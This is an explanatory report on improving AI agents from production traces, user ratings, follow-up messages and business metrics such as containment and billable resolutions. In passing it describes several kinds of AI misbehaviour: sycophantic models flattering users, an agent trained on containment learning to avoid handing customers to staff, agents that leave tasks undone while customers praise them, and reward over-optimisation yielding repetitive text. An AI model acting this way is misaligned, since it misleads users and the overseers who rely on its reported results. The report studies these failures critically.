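*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that repairs small models once their failures are known. Each of these models does one job, such as sorting customers' requests by type. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the small model's traces. A person or an automatic judge has already given each trace a verdict, a corrected answer and a reason.

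In one test, the team deployed a small model to sort 2,999 requests from CLINC150, a public dataset, into 30 types. The model sorted 453 of them wrongly. The agent separated these failures from the successes and clustered them by cause. The model had confused requests to change the language with requests to translate, 25 times in each direction. It had also sorted questions that began with "how long" as questions about the time, which explained 39 of its 40 failures on flight status.

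The agent then sets aside clusters that training couldn't fix, such as those caused by a badly written prompt or an ambiguous request. For each remaining cluster, it writes new requests that should trigger the suspected failure and sends them to the deployed model. If the model fails again, the problem is systematic, and the new failures also become training data.

The training data combines corrected failures with similar requests that need a different answer. For instance, the agent pairs a request to change the language with one that mentions a language but asks for a translation. If the model was already trained for the task, the agent adds some of the old examples to keep the new version from getting worse on them. Training always restarts from the base model, so engineers can undo a bad dataset by going back to the previous one. By default, the agent accepts a new version only if it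 scores at least 96% on the old failures and makes at most two mistakes on a sample of requests that the old version handled correctly.

For the sorting task, the agent built 1,254 training examples. The version trained on them fixed 450 of the 453 failures and still gave correct answers to 197 of 198 requests that had been answered correctly before. One of the three remaining failures was a labeling error in the dataset. When the agent added 17 examples to fix the other two, the share of failures fixed fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the agent restored the earlier version. The repair took about an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

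Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure is the share of all requests that the old model sorted correctly, and the second is the share of its failures that the new model fixed. The new model was trained on corrected versions of those failures, so the result shows that it learned its corrections but doesn't show how well it would handle new requests. One new mistake among 198 requests is encouraging, but the true rate could still be about 2%, or roughly 50 new mistakes among the 2,546 requests the old model got right.

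In a second test, the model had to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. Before the repair, it produced 11,367 false names and missed 1,890 real ones. The F1 score, which combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of real names found, rose from 0.345 to 0.810 after the repair. Retraining was only part of the repair, because the agent also switched to a larger model and set a higher confidence threshold, 0.99, for reporting a name.

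The team also simulated production logs in which a growing share of examples would teach a model the wrong behaviour. In one school maths problem, they changed "bought" to "didn't buy" but kept the same expected answer. Pioneer Agent tries to identify and exclude such examples. Over three rounds, its accuracy on maths problems rose from 75.9% to 81.2%, while a simpler system that retrained on everything fell from 71.6% to 64.7%.

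That comparison gives Pioneer Agent an advantage. The simpler system trained on some of its own uncorrected mistakes and always deployed its latest version, while Pioneer Agent returned to the previous version whenever the new one was worse, so its score could not fall. In a more controlled test on 572 problems, every method had access to correct answers. Pioneer Agent reached 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for training on everything and 71.2% for training only on clean examples from the original dataset. Filtering out harmful examples clearly helped, but learning from the remaining noisy examples added only one percentage point, or about six problems.

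### Repairs that leave the weights alone

A company can also repair an agent by changing the text it reads. *Learning on the Job*, discussed earlier, tested such repairs in experiments from July 2026. Agents attempted 97 banking tasks four times each with a simulated customer, and all of them could search about 700 policy documents. The written lessons were short rules of the form "when this happens, do that", and a correction gave the right sequence of actions.

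| Average success over four attempts | No memory | Success or failure only | Corrections after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The gains came from repeated attempts at the same tasks. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. In the first round, when each task was new, the agent did no better than one without a memory, even though its memory already held lessons from earlier tasks. For a shop, this suggests that written lessons help more with recurring problems than with new ones.

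Corrections enabled Mistral Large to solve 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without a memory, compared with 5 for verdicts alone. However, an agent that learned from verdicts was more consistent. It repeated a success on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections. This may be because the agent that learned from verdicts could keep only solutions it had found itself.

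A company can keep using a written memory when it changes models, whereas it would have to repeat much of the work of retraining a model's weights. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had written, well above its rate with its own rules. Mistral's rules also raised Sonnet's success rate from 24.8% to 31.4%.

The main weakness of these experiments is that all the feedback was correct. If a company stored a lesson in the agent's memory after every alarm from the invented detector, most of those lessons would be false. Each condition also ran only once, and the authors work for the company that makes the memory system.

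Foundry's agent optimizer makes similar repairs to an agent's configuration. Microsoft (2026) introduced it in a private preview in June. It can rewrite the agent's instructions, add "skills" (reusable written procedures) or choose a different model. In November, Microsoft described how companies can connect it to production traffic. Foundry scores live traces on, for example, whether the tool results support the reply, whether the agent followed its instructions and whether it called the right tool.

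When a score drops, engineers first rule out causes that a new configuration would not fix. A tool may be down, customers may have started asking for something new, or someone may have changed the grading prompt. If the agent is at fault, the system samples recent traces, and people review the labels on them. According to Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry*, a model called the reflector then reads traces from the agent's evaluations, works out why the agent scored poorly and proposes specific changes. The optimizer tests and ranks the resulting versions. An engineer reviews the chosen version, which must also pass regression tests on examples that the optimizer has not used.

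Microsoft lists unsafe retries among the failures that flagged traces of a refund agent often reveal. Developers could instruct the agent to check whether a payment went through before trying again. Changing the payment tool to reject duplicate refunds would be safer, because the agent might ignore the instruction. If a mistake keeps recurring, a skill may be the better fix. *Learning agent skills from production traces*, by Komma, Kim and colleagues, uses repeated mistakes in the traces as the starting point for improving an agent's skills.

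An engineer can read a changed instruction and remove it within minutes, which is much harder with a change to the weights. But a small change in wording can do damage, as Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code's replies did, so edits to instructions need regression tests as much as retraining does. Foundry's optimizer and training options are still in preview, although its tool for finding patterns in traces is generally available, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

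### What consent, retention and redaction hide

Every search described here depends on which records the company may keep and read. Sharma and colleagues studied only consumer conversations on Claude.ai, not agents that businesses build on Claude. A shop therefore can't use the study's failure rates to estimate how often its refund agent fails, and would have to search its own logs. Anthropic's privacy restrictions also limited the study to single conversations, so it could not detect harm that developed over several visits.

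How long a company keeps conversations affects which trends it can detect. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited period and rated ones for longer, so a team looking back over a year had to use the rated ones. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The team could not tell whether the new models had caused the rise. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Archiving a random sample of all conversations throughout the year would have ruled out a change in who left ratings as the explanation.

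Short retention also makes slow failures hard to trace. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, backups failed unnoticed for 60 days. A team that deletes its traces after 30 days could discover such a failure but couldn't examine the run in which it began.

Removing personal details can hide failures even when the trace is kept. Foundry redacts private content by default when it turns traces into a dataset. If redaction replaces every customer's name with the same blank, a refund to the wrong customer looks just like a correct one. Giving each name its own code, and using the same code throughout the trace, would protect the customer's identity and still reveal the mismatch.

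A harder problem is that nobody read the raw conversations in the main Claude study. This protected users, but it also meant that nobody could check whether a flagged conversation was a real failure. The person who checked Opus's grades used conversations that users had rated. The test of Haiku's screening and the record of changes over time also used rated conversations, so all three depend on the minority of users who give a thumbs up or down.

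## What users' ratings and reactions measure

A thumbs-up indicates a good answer only if the user noticed how good the answer was, could judge it, chose to respond, and was responding to that answer rather than something else. Implicit feedback, such as a correction or a repeated question, has to meet the same conditions. Someone also has to interpret it correctly, because the user did not mean it as a rating.

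| Condition | How a rating can fail it | How a reaction can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| The user noticed the quality | The customer rates a promised refund before learning that the payment failed | The customer stays quiet because the cancelled parcel is not due until Friday |
| The user could judge it | The customer likes a confident but wrong account of the return policy | The customer follows the wrong advice without objecting |
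| The user chose to respond | A satisfied customer closes the window without rating | A frustrated customer gives up instead of correcting the agent |
| The user judged this answer | The thumbs-down is for the shop's 30-day limit | The customer repeats a question because the page froze |

### Explicit ratings and who leaves them

People often complain about one detail of something they like. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) compared written comments with satisfaction scores in two product surveys. Positive comments usually came from satisfied users, but negative comments were a poor sign of dissatisfaction. Many people who gave the product a high score still reported a problem, probably because they hoped somebody would fix it. A thumbs-down on an agent's reply could likewise mean that the user disliked the whole reply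 or only one detail, and there is usually no comment to show which.

Users' opinions of an item also affect whether they rate it at all. In a survey of music listeners in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), about 65% said their opinion of a song influenced whether they rated it. Most of them rated songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral about.

An invented example shows how far this self-selection can distort a score. An agent sends 1,000,000 replies, and 10% are bad. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the good replies and a thumbs-down to 0.1%. They give a thumbs-up to 0.2% of the bad replies and a thumbs-down to 3%.

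| | Replies | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 890,100 |
| Bad | 100,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 96,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 9,200 | 3,900 | 986,900 |

About 30% of the 13,100 ratings are thumbs-down, three times the true share of bad replies. The thumbs-down share can also change over time when the quality of the replies doesn't. If a new page layout makes the thumbs-down button easier to find and users click it twice as often, the share rises to 46%.

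Self-selection can also make a product look better than it is. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model to predict what ratings a chat service would have received from customers who left none. Those customers probably had worse experiences than the ones who left ratings, though the predictions still needed checking. Dissatisfied users may also stop using the product, so surveys miss them. In an example calculation from *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023), 60% of users are satisfied and the dissatisfied ones are 30 percentage points less likely to return, so a survey of active users would show 68% satisfaction.

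### Correcting ratings by weighting

The standard correction weights each rated reply by 1 divided by its chance of getting a rating. In the invented example, that chance is 1.1% for good replies and 3.2% for bad ones, so each rated good reply counts as about 91 replies and each rated bad reply as about 31. The 9,900 rated good replies then count as 900,000 and the 3,200 rated bad ones as 100,000, which gives the true share of bad replies, 10%.

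The company cannot do this calculation from its log, because it sees only the totals in the bottom row of the table. Thumbs alone cannot distinguish this situation from one in which 30% of replies are bad and users are less inclined to complain. The totals would be the same if bad replies got a thumbs-down 1% of the time and a thumbs-up 0.07% of the time, while good replies got a thumbs-up 1.3% of the time and a thumbs-down 0.13% of the time.

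Companies can weight ratings by topic instead, because they know how common each topic is. If refund questions make up 5% of traffic but 20% of ratings, the company counts their ratings as 5% of the score. This stops one topic from dominating the score, but it doesn't correct for angry customers being more likely to rate within each topic.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested such corrections at Cisco. They simulated users who rated selectively, using a public dataset of replies graded by GPT-4. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped replies by topic but were given little outside information about response rates still missed by 22 to 33 points. A model that started from rough assumptions about those rates came within 4 to 13 points.

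Morandi and Viswanathan suggest getting these assumptions from the feedback itself, using how often thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them. But both figures are the same in the two invented situations above, even though 10% of replies are bad in one and 30% in the other, so the company needs evidence from outside the ratings. For instance, it could have people grade 1,000 randomly chosen replies, which would measure a 10% failure rate to within about 2 percentage points. It would then no longer need the thumbs to estimate quality, although they would still help it collect examples of failures that users notice.

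### Implicit feedback in follow-up messages

Far more users write another message than press a rating button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in two public collections of chatbot logs. WildChat contains conversations with people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS contains conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and has more odd or poorly defined requests than WildChat.

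The team sorted every user message after the first into six types: praise, rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and explaining how to fix it, asking for missing information, and no feedback. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for larger samples. When labelling whole conversations, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

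In the hand-labelled conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, most of it negative and little of it praise. But these conversations were fairly long, and other estimates for WildChat are lower. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classified 17% of follow-up messages as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neither. The counts in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) imply that about 38% of follow-ups contain feedback. The estimates probably differ partly because Jin and colleagues define feedback to include any message that refines or clarifies an earlier request. A company that tracks negative reactions over time should therefore keep its definition and classifier fixed, or regrade the old conversations whenever it changes either.

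Praise was also an unreliable sign of a good answer. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised the model for fulfilling requests it should have refused.

### Why complaints helped on one test and hurt on another

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using the complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to the original requests, either from scratch or given the first answer and the user's complaint about it. They trained each model on answers from 20,000 conversations, then tested the trained models on MTBench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench.

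| Training answers (WildChat logs) | MTBench: Vicuna | MTBench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement came from copying a stronger model. Across four comparisons on the same requests, including those on the LMSYS logs, letting GPT-4o-mini read the complaint raised the MTBench score in three and lowered the WildBench score in all four.

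The likely reason is that a complaint often adds a new requirement. Suppose a user asks for a plot and then for a label on the vertical axis. The training example pairs the first request with a plot that has the label, so the model learns to guess at wishes the user has not expressed. Guessing can help with a short, vague question, but WildBench requests already give detailed instructions, and guessing may lead the model away from them.

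A comparison on the LMSYS logs supports this explanation. An AI grader chose between an answer written with the complaint and one written from scratch. It chose the answer written with the complaint 48% of the time when it was given both the request and the complaint, and 19% of the time when it was given only the original request. Liu and colleagues also suggest that WildBench may be too hard for this kind of training to help, and their experiments do not rule that out.

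They also tried a simpler method, which encourages answers that drew praise and discourages answers that drew complaints. Training Vicuna this way on WildChat logs barely changed its MTBench score and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 24.3.

### More recent training on user conversations

More recent experiments show that follow-up messages can improve a model on harder tasks too, if they are filtered first. Jin and colleagues, at Meta, had a model rewrite its answers using the user's follow-up, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. An AI judge compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on held-out WildChat conversations. The model won 52.0% of these comparisons, against 46.3% for a version trained on rewrites made without the feedback.

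Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored worse than the original answer. Training raised the win rate by 23.4 points with this filter and by only 2.5 points without it. The users' messages thus helped little until a separate measure of quality had removed many of the examples.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, instead had the model reread its own answer with the user's next message in view. For each word or word fragment, they calculated

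A = log π(word | conversation, next message) − log π(word | conversation)

Training makes a word more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the user objects. If the objection lowers the probability of the first extra word from 60% to 6% (invented numbers), A is −2.3 and the model learns to stop sooner. When the user changes the subject, A is usually close to zero, so the model learns little.

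Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on difficult maths and coding requests rose from 14.0 to 15.5. When it was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7 and its maths and coding score fell to 13.4. The method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from a user's attempt to push the model into bad behaviour.

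Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on users' reactions in WildChat and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when it was trained with a conventional reward model. These results are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues, but they come mostly from benchmarks and AI judges, and the original users were not asked whether the new answers served them better.

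Repeated training is also riskier than a single round. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a small model as a shopping assistant for simulated customers and trained it every night on attempts that customers seemed to approve of. A separate model classified the customers' reactions, and it mislabeled polite exits such as "thank you so much for trying" as approval. In three of five runs, the assistant almost stopped buying anything after one night of training on one to three such mistakes.

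Kongsilp then had the reader first decide whether the customer had given a clear verdict. On recorded reactions, this cut the share of polite complaints and exits it misread as success from 15.8% to 1.0%. For two weeks, four of five new runs stayed close to a version trained on the true outcomes, but then they declined too, for unknown reasons. Kongsilp had written the new reader's instructions after seeing the earlier failures and included an example nearly identical to them. The improvement may therefore be smaller with real customers, who have other ways of being polite.

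### How people rate answers that agree with them

Interpreting user feedback more accurately does not help if users prefer worse answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much.

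In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an answer that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable or a critical model over eight rounds.

Participants rated the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the agreeable model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But the agreeable answers also made them 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were smallest in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received agreeable answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

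A 2025 preprint with the same title found that the live-chat results held after adjusting for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. The agreeable model scored 0.38 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, and willingness to repair the relationship was 0.51 points lower.

In the experiments, the researchers asked every participant for a rating, so self-selection cannot explain why the agreeable answers scored higher, and neither can confusion about which answer people were rating. The problem is that people are poor judges of advice about themselves. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said in Stanford's March 2026 account that users know models flatter them. Yet participants often described the agreeable model as "objective" or "fair". Telling them that an answer came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce its influence on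 their judgement.

Cheng and colleagues included no neutral answer for comparison, so the higher ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. In the live conversations, they also could not know who had been at fault, and some participants may have deserved support. They measured intentions after a single session, so it is unknown whether people later apologised less in real life.

### Three reactions that are easy to misread

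A user may give a thumbs-down to a correct refusal, as the customer who asks for a refund on day 45 might. Even a small number of these ratings can affect training. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 unjustified complaints about refusals in a dataset that ended up with roughly 186,000 examples. On sensitive requests that a model ought to refuse, their smaller reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But the corrections also made it worse at identifying wrong refusals. On harmless requests, it preferred the helpful answer 72.0% of the time with them and 97.0% without. A shop can avoid this trade-off in its refund cases by checking the purchase date instead of guessing from the customer's tone.

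Conversely, a user may praise an agent that is confidently wrong. In τ²-Bench, the simulated customer cannot see the company's database and often thanks the agent for work it has not done. In one conversation from Kongsilp, a customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, the agent did not complete the task, and the customer called the result perfect. The model used to interpret reactions correctly classified the customer as satisfied, but 80% of the conversations it accepted for training were failures. Detecting such failures requires evidence that the customer did not have, such as the state of the database. The same lack of information may help explain why users gave the flagged Claude conversations above-average ratings.

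Users most often react by leaving without comment, either because the task is done or because it seems hopeless. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 requests for purchase advice. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing further on the subject, and none of the 67 records showed whether the user bought anything.

Any fixed rule for interpreting silence produces errors. In the invented example, counting silence as approval would label 96,800 bad replies as good, and counting it as rejection would label 890,100 good replies as bad. Ignoring silence avoids both errors but leaves little to learn from. Kongsilp's more cautious reader accepted only 10% to 13% of the assistant's successful attempts in the four runs that did not collapse at once. The last step before the silence can help interpret it, as it did in Amazon's analysis of Alexa requests.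 For the remaining cases, the shop could contact a random sample of silent customers, although some will not answer that either.

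## What business metrics measure

Companies can also judge an agent by their *business telemetry*, the figures that software records automatically, such as sales, reopened tickets and cancelled subscriptions. These figures do not require anyone to react to the agent's replies, so they also cover customers who left without giving feedback. But each figure depends on a rule for what counts as success, and some failures satisfy that rule.

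| Measure | What counts as success | A failure that also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion acceptance | The developer accepts a proposed edit | The developer accepts the edit, then rewrites it |
| Code kept | The edit is still in the code after a set interval | Nobody has looked at the faulty code since |
| Ticket resolution | The ticket passes the company's test for a solved problem | The customer gave up |
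| Containment | The conversation ends without a transfer to a human | The customer could not find the way to a human |
| Conversion | The customer buys, subscribes or signs up | The customer returns the goods a week later |
| Retention | The user comes back after a set period | The user comes back because the problem persists |
| Revenue | The customer pays | The customer forgot to cancel |

Cursor tracks whether its agent's edits stay in the codebase, and OpenAI tracks whether people return to ChatGPT. Whether a high figure is good depends on the product. A long conversation suggests that a user is enjoying an entertainment chatbot, but a customer who wants a refund would prefer a short one.

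### Containment without resolution

Containment is easy to compute because the log shows every transfer. Each contained conversation also saves staff time. In an invented example, the shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations, and an update then makes the option to speak to a human harder to find.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the agent | 550 | 560 |
| Abandoned by the customer | 150 | 290 |
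| Handed to staff | 300 | 150 |
| Containment | 70% | 85% |
| Share solved by the agent | 55% | 56% |

Staff receive 150 fewer conversations, but the agent solves only 10 more and customers abandon 140 more. If staff solve 90% of what reaches them, the number of customers whose problem is solved, by the agent or by staff, falls from 820 to 695. A team that watched only containment would release this update, and a model trained to raise containment could learn on its own to avoid handoffs.

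A real rise in containment should also show up in other measures. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a referral programme at T-Tech. In an eight-day A/B test with about 17,500 conversations in each group, containment, the share of conversations closed without a human, was 80.8% with the agent and 63.3% with the old bot, which followed fixed procedures. The share of repeat contacts within 48 hours was 28.9% with the agent and 34.1% with the old bot. Experts who reviewed a sample found at least one mistake in 9.3% of the agent's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's.

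The repeat-contact data make it unlikely that customers simply gave up on the new agent, although customers who give up for good do not make contact again either. The expert review covers those cases, because a reviewer can spot a wrong answer that the customer accepted.

### What companies charge for as a resolution

Some companies that sell support agents charge for each resolution, so they have to define the term in writing. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent, Fin, resolves. According to Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "Ok thanks" after Fin's last answer. It is "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help, which can mean 24 hours of silence. Intercom states that a frustrated customer who leaves this way also counts as an assumed resolution.

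Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. It charges nothing if Fin detects the customer's frustration and hands over to a human, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer never answered. In the invented example, if every customer who gave up did so after an answer and never returned, the update would raise billable resolutions from 700 to 850 and the charge from $693 to $841.50.

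Its competitor Zendesk waits 72 hours, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent solved the problem. If so, Zendesk calls the resolution "verified" and charges for it. Otherwise, it calls the resolution "contained" and doesn't charge. This test is stricter than relying on silence alone, but the model reads only the text, so it could verify a resolution in which the agent promised a refund that never went through.

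A change in definition can also raise the score. Until May 18, 2026, Zendesk's headline automation rate counted only verified resolutions. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate now includes contained resolutions too. A client with 500 verified and 150 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would see its rate rise from 50% to 65% with no change in the agent. Zendesk recalculated the rate for up to two years of past conversations, so its dashboard remains consistent, but a client who compares the new rate with a report saved in April would see a false improvement.

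Sierra, another seller of support agents, agrees on the criteria with each client. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists resolved conversations, "saved" cancellations and sales of extra products among the outcomes clients pay for, and says there is usually no charge when a human has to take over. Resolution rates from different vendors are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

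### Delay, attribution and confounding

Many business outcomes take weeks to measure, whereas a thumbs-up arrives within seconds of the reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) defines day-30 retention as the share of users who use the chatbot on the 30th day after their first conversation. Measuring it takes at least 30 days, during which each group of users must keep the same version. A company that releases a new version every week would therefore be training on results from a version several releases old.

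It is also hard to attribute an outcome to one step of a long run. Suppose a customer stops buying from the shop after a refund conversation in which the agent did five things well and looked up the wrong order once. If training uses only the final outcome, it makes all six steps less likely. The good steps will also appear in successful conversations, so the undeserved penalties average out, but only over thousands of runs.

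One remedy is to add a reward for each turn. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) uses a simulated customer, who scores the whole conversation at the end, and a model that grades every turn against a list of principles. The reward for turn *t* is

r(t) = w₁ · s₁(t) + w₂ · s₂(t) + …

where s₁(t) is the grade on the first principle and w₁ is its weight. If "use the right order" has a weight of 0.7 and "be polite" a weight of 0.3, a polite turn about the wrong order earns 0.3 and a polite turn about the right one earns 1. This tells training which step to change. But the grades are a model's opinion, and a company that turns to business outcomes often does so to avoid relying on such opinions.

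Business figures also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. A discount raises sales, and customers ask different questions in December than in October. Suppose the agent solves 80% of delivery questions and 40% of refund requests. If each makes up half of the conversations, the agent solves 60% overall. If delivery questions rise to four-fifths of conversations before Christmas, it solves 72%, even though it has not improved at either task.

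Random assignment removes this problem because both groups face the same season and prices and have a similar mix of customers. Chai Research, the company behind Irvine and colleagues' study, ran its tests at different times of day and year, so it compared each version only with a control group from the same test.

Statistical adjustment is a weaker substitute for random assignment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora. Researchers also tried to estimate the long-term effect of the advertising without using the random assignment. Even with detailed controls, their estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

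### When a short-term figure can stand in for a long-term one

Few companies can wait six months for each decision, so they use early figures to predict later ones. Meta, for instance, has used Love Reactions, heart emojis on its chatbot's replies, partly because they go with higher retention. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a formal version of this approach, the *surrogate index*. It combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome:

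μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the long-term outcome, such as whether the customer buys again within six months. S stands for the short-term measures, X for what the company knew about the customer beforehand, and E[ ] for the average. The company first estimates μ from earlier customers whose outcomes it already knows. It then runs a short A/B test, calculates μ for every customer in it, and compares the two groups' average μ.

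*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for this to work. First, the company must assign versions at random, or at least in a way unrelated to the outcome after accounting for X. Second, among customers with the same S and X, knowing which version they used must not help predict Y. Under this *surrogate condition*, any effect of the version on the long-term outcome must show up in the short-term measures. Third, S and X must predict Y equally well in the old data and the new test, a condition called *comparability*.

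The containment example violates the surrogate condition. Suppose 60% of customers whose problem the agent solved buy again within six months, compared with 20% of those who gave up and 40% of those who spoke to staff. Before the update, 360 of the 700 contained customers buy again, or 51.4%. If containment is the only short-term measure, the index is 51.4% for every contained customer and 40% for every transferred customer.

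| Customers who buy again | |
|---|---|
| Before the update | 48.0% |
| After the update, predicted from containment | 49.7% |
| After the update, actual | 45.4% |

The index predicts a gain, but the shop loses customers. Contained customers are now less likely to buy again (46.4%) because more of them gave up. Statisticians call this reversal the *surrogate paradox*. The shop could avoid it here by recording solved and abandoned conversations separately, since the index would then predict the correct 45.4%.

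Adding more short-term measures does not always make the index more accurate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that the index can fail even if these measures capture the version's whole effect. For example, people with a lot of free time may use a chatbot heavily this week and still use it next year. If the company cannot observe free time, it will overestimate how much an extra hour of use this week increases retention.

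The method can work well in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from those estimated from actual revenue. But targeting customers to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the company's existing policy.

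Simpler measures are often good enough for product decisions. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that effects rarely change sign over time, and that it is often hard to find a better predictor than the early value of the long-term metric itself. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 A/B tests.

The exceptions include changes to content quality, which are probably the closest parallel to changes in an agent's answers. Facebook removed several quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Facebook also found that sending people only relevant notifications reduced the time they spent on the site at first and increased it after a year. A chatbot that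 flatters its users could similarly make them more active at first and less active later, though nobody has shown this in a comparable long experiment.

An update to an agent can also break a past correlation between an early metric and a later one. One workshop participant described a company that finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everybody a notification on day 7, it raises day-7 activity without giving anyone a reason to stay. A short test can also miss later effects of a permanent change, because users keep dealing with the new agent long after the test ends, and some effects may not appear in the first week.

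### Business outcomes as training rewards

Meta has trained a model directly on a business metric. Its advertising software includes a tool that rewrites an advertiser's text in several versions for the advertiser to choose from. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained this tool's model to write text that more people click on. Advertisers usually want sales, but sales are so rare that the figures are very noisy. The team therefore used the *click-through rate*, the number of clicks divided by the number of times an ad appears.

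An ad's click-through rate also depends on its picture, its audience and the product. The team therefore used old ads that advertisers had run with several human-written texts while keeping everything else the same. For each pair of texts, it marked the one with the higher rate as better. About 7 million such pairs went into a reward model, which learned a score *r* for each text so that

P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

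A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. The reward model picked the better text in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, only slightly above chance. Meta then used reinforcement learning to train the ad-writing model to raise the score. It applied a KL penalty, and also a length penalty because the model tended to write long ads. After a certain point, the score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version.

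From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either this model, AdLlama, or one trained only to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so it is fairly clear that the rate rose but uncertain by how much. Advertisers also created 18.5% more text variations with AdLlama. Because Facebook favours the variations that perform best, part of the gain may come from having more texts to choose from.

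The experiment shows that even a weak reward model can improve a live metric. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they did not report sales or measure whether people were glad they had clicked.

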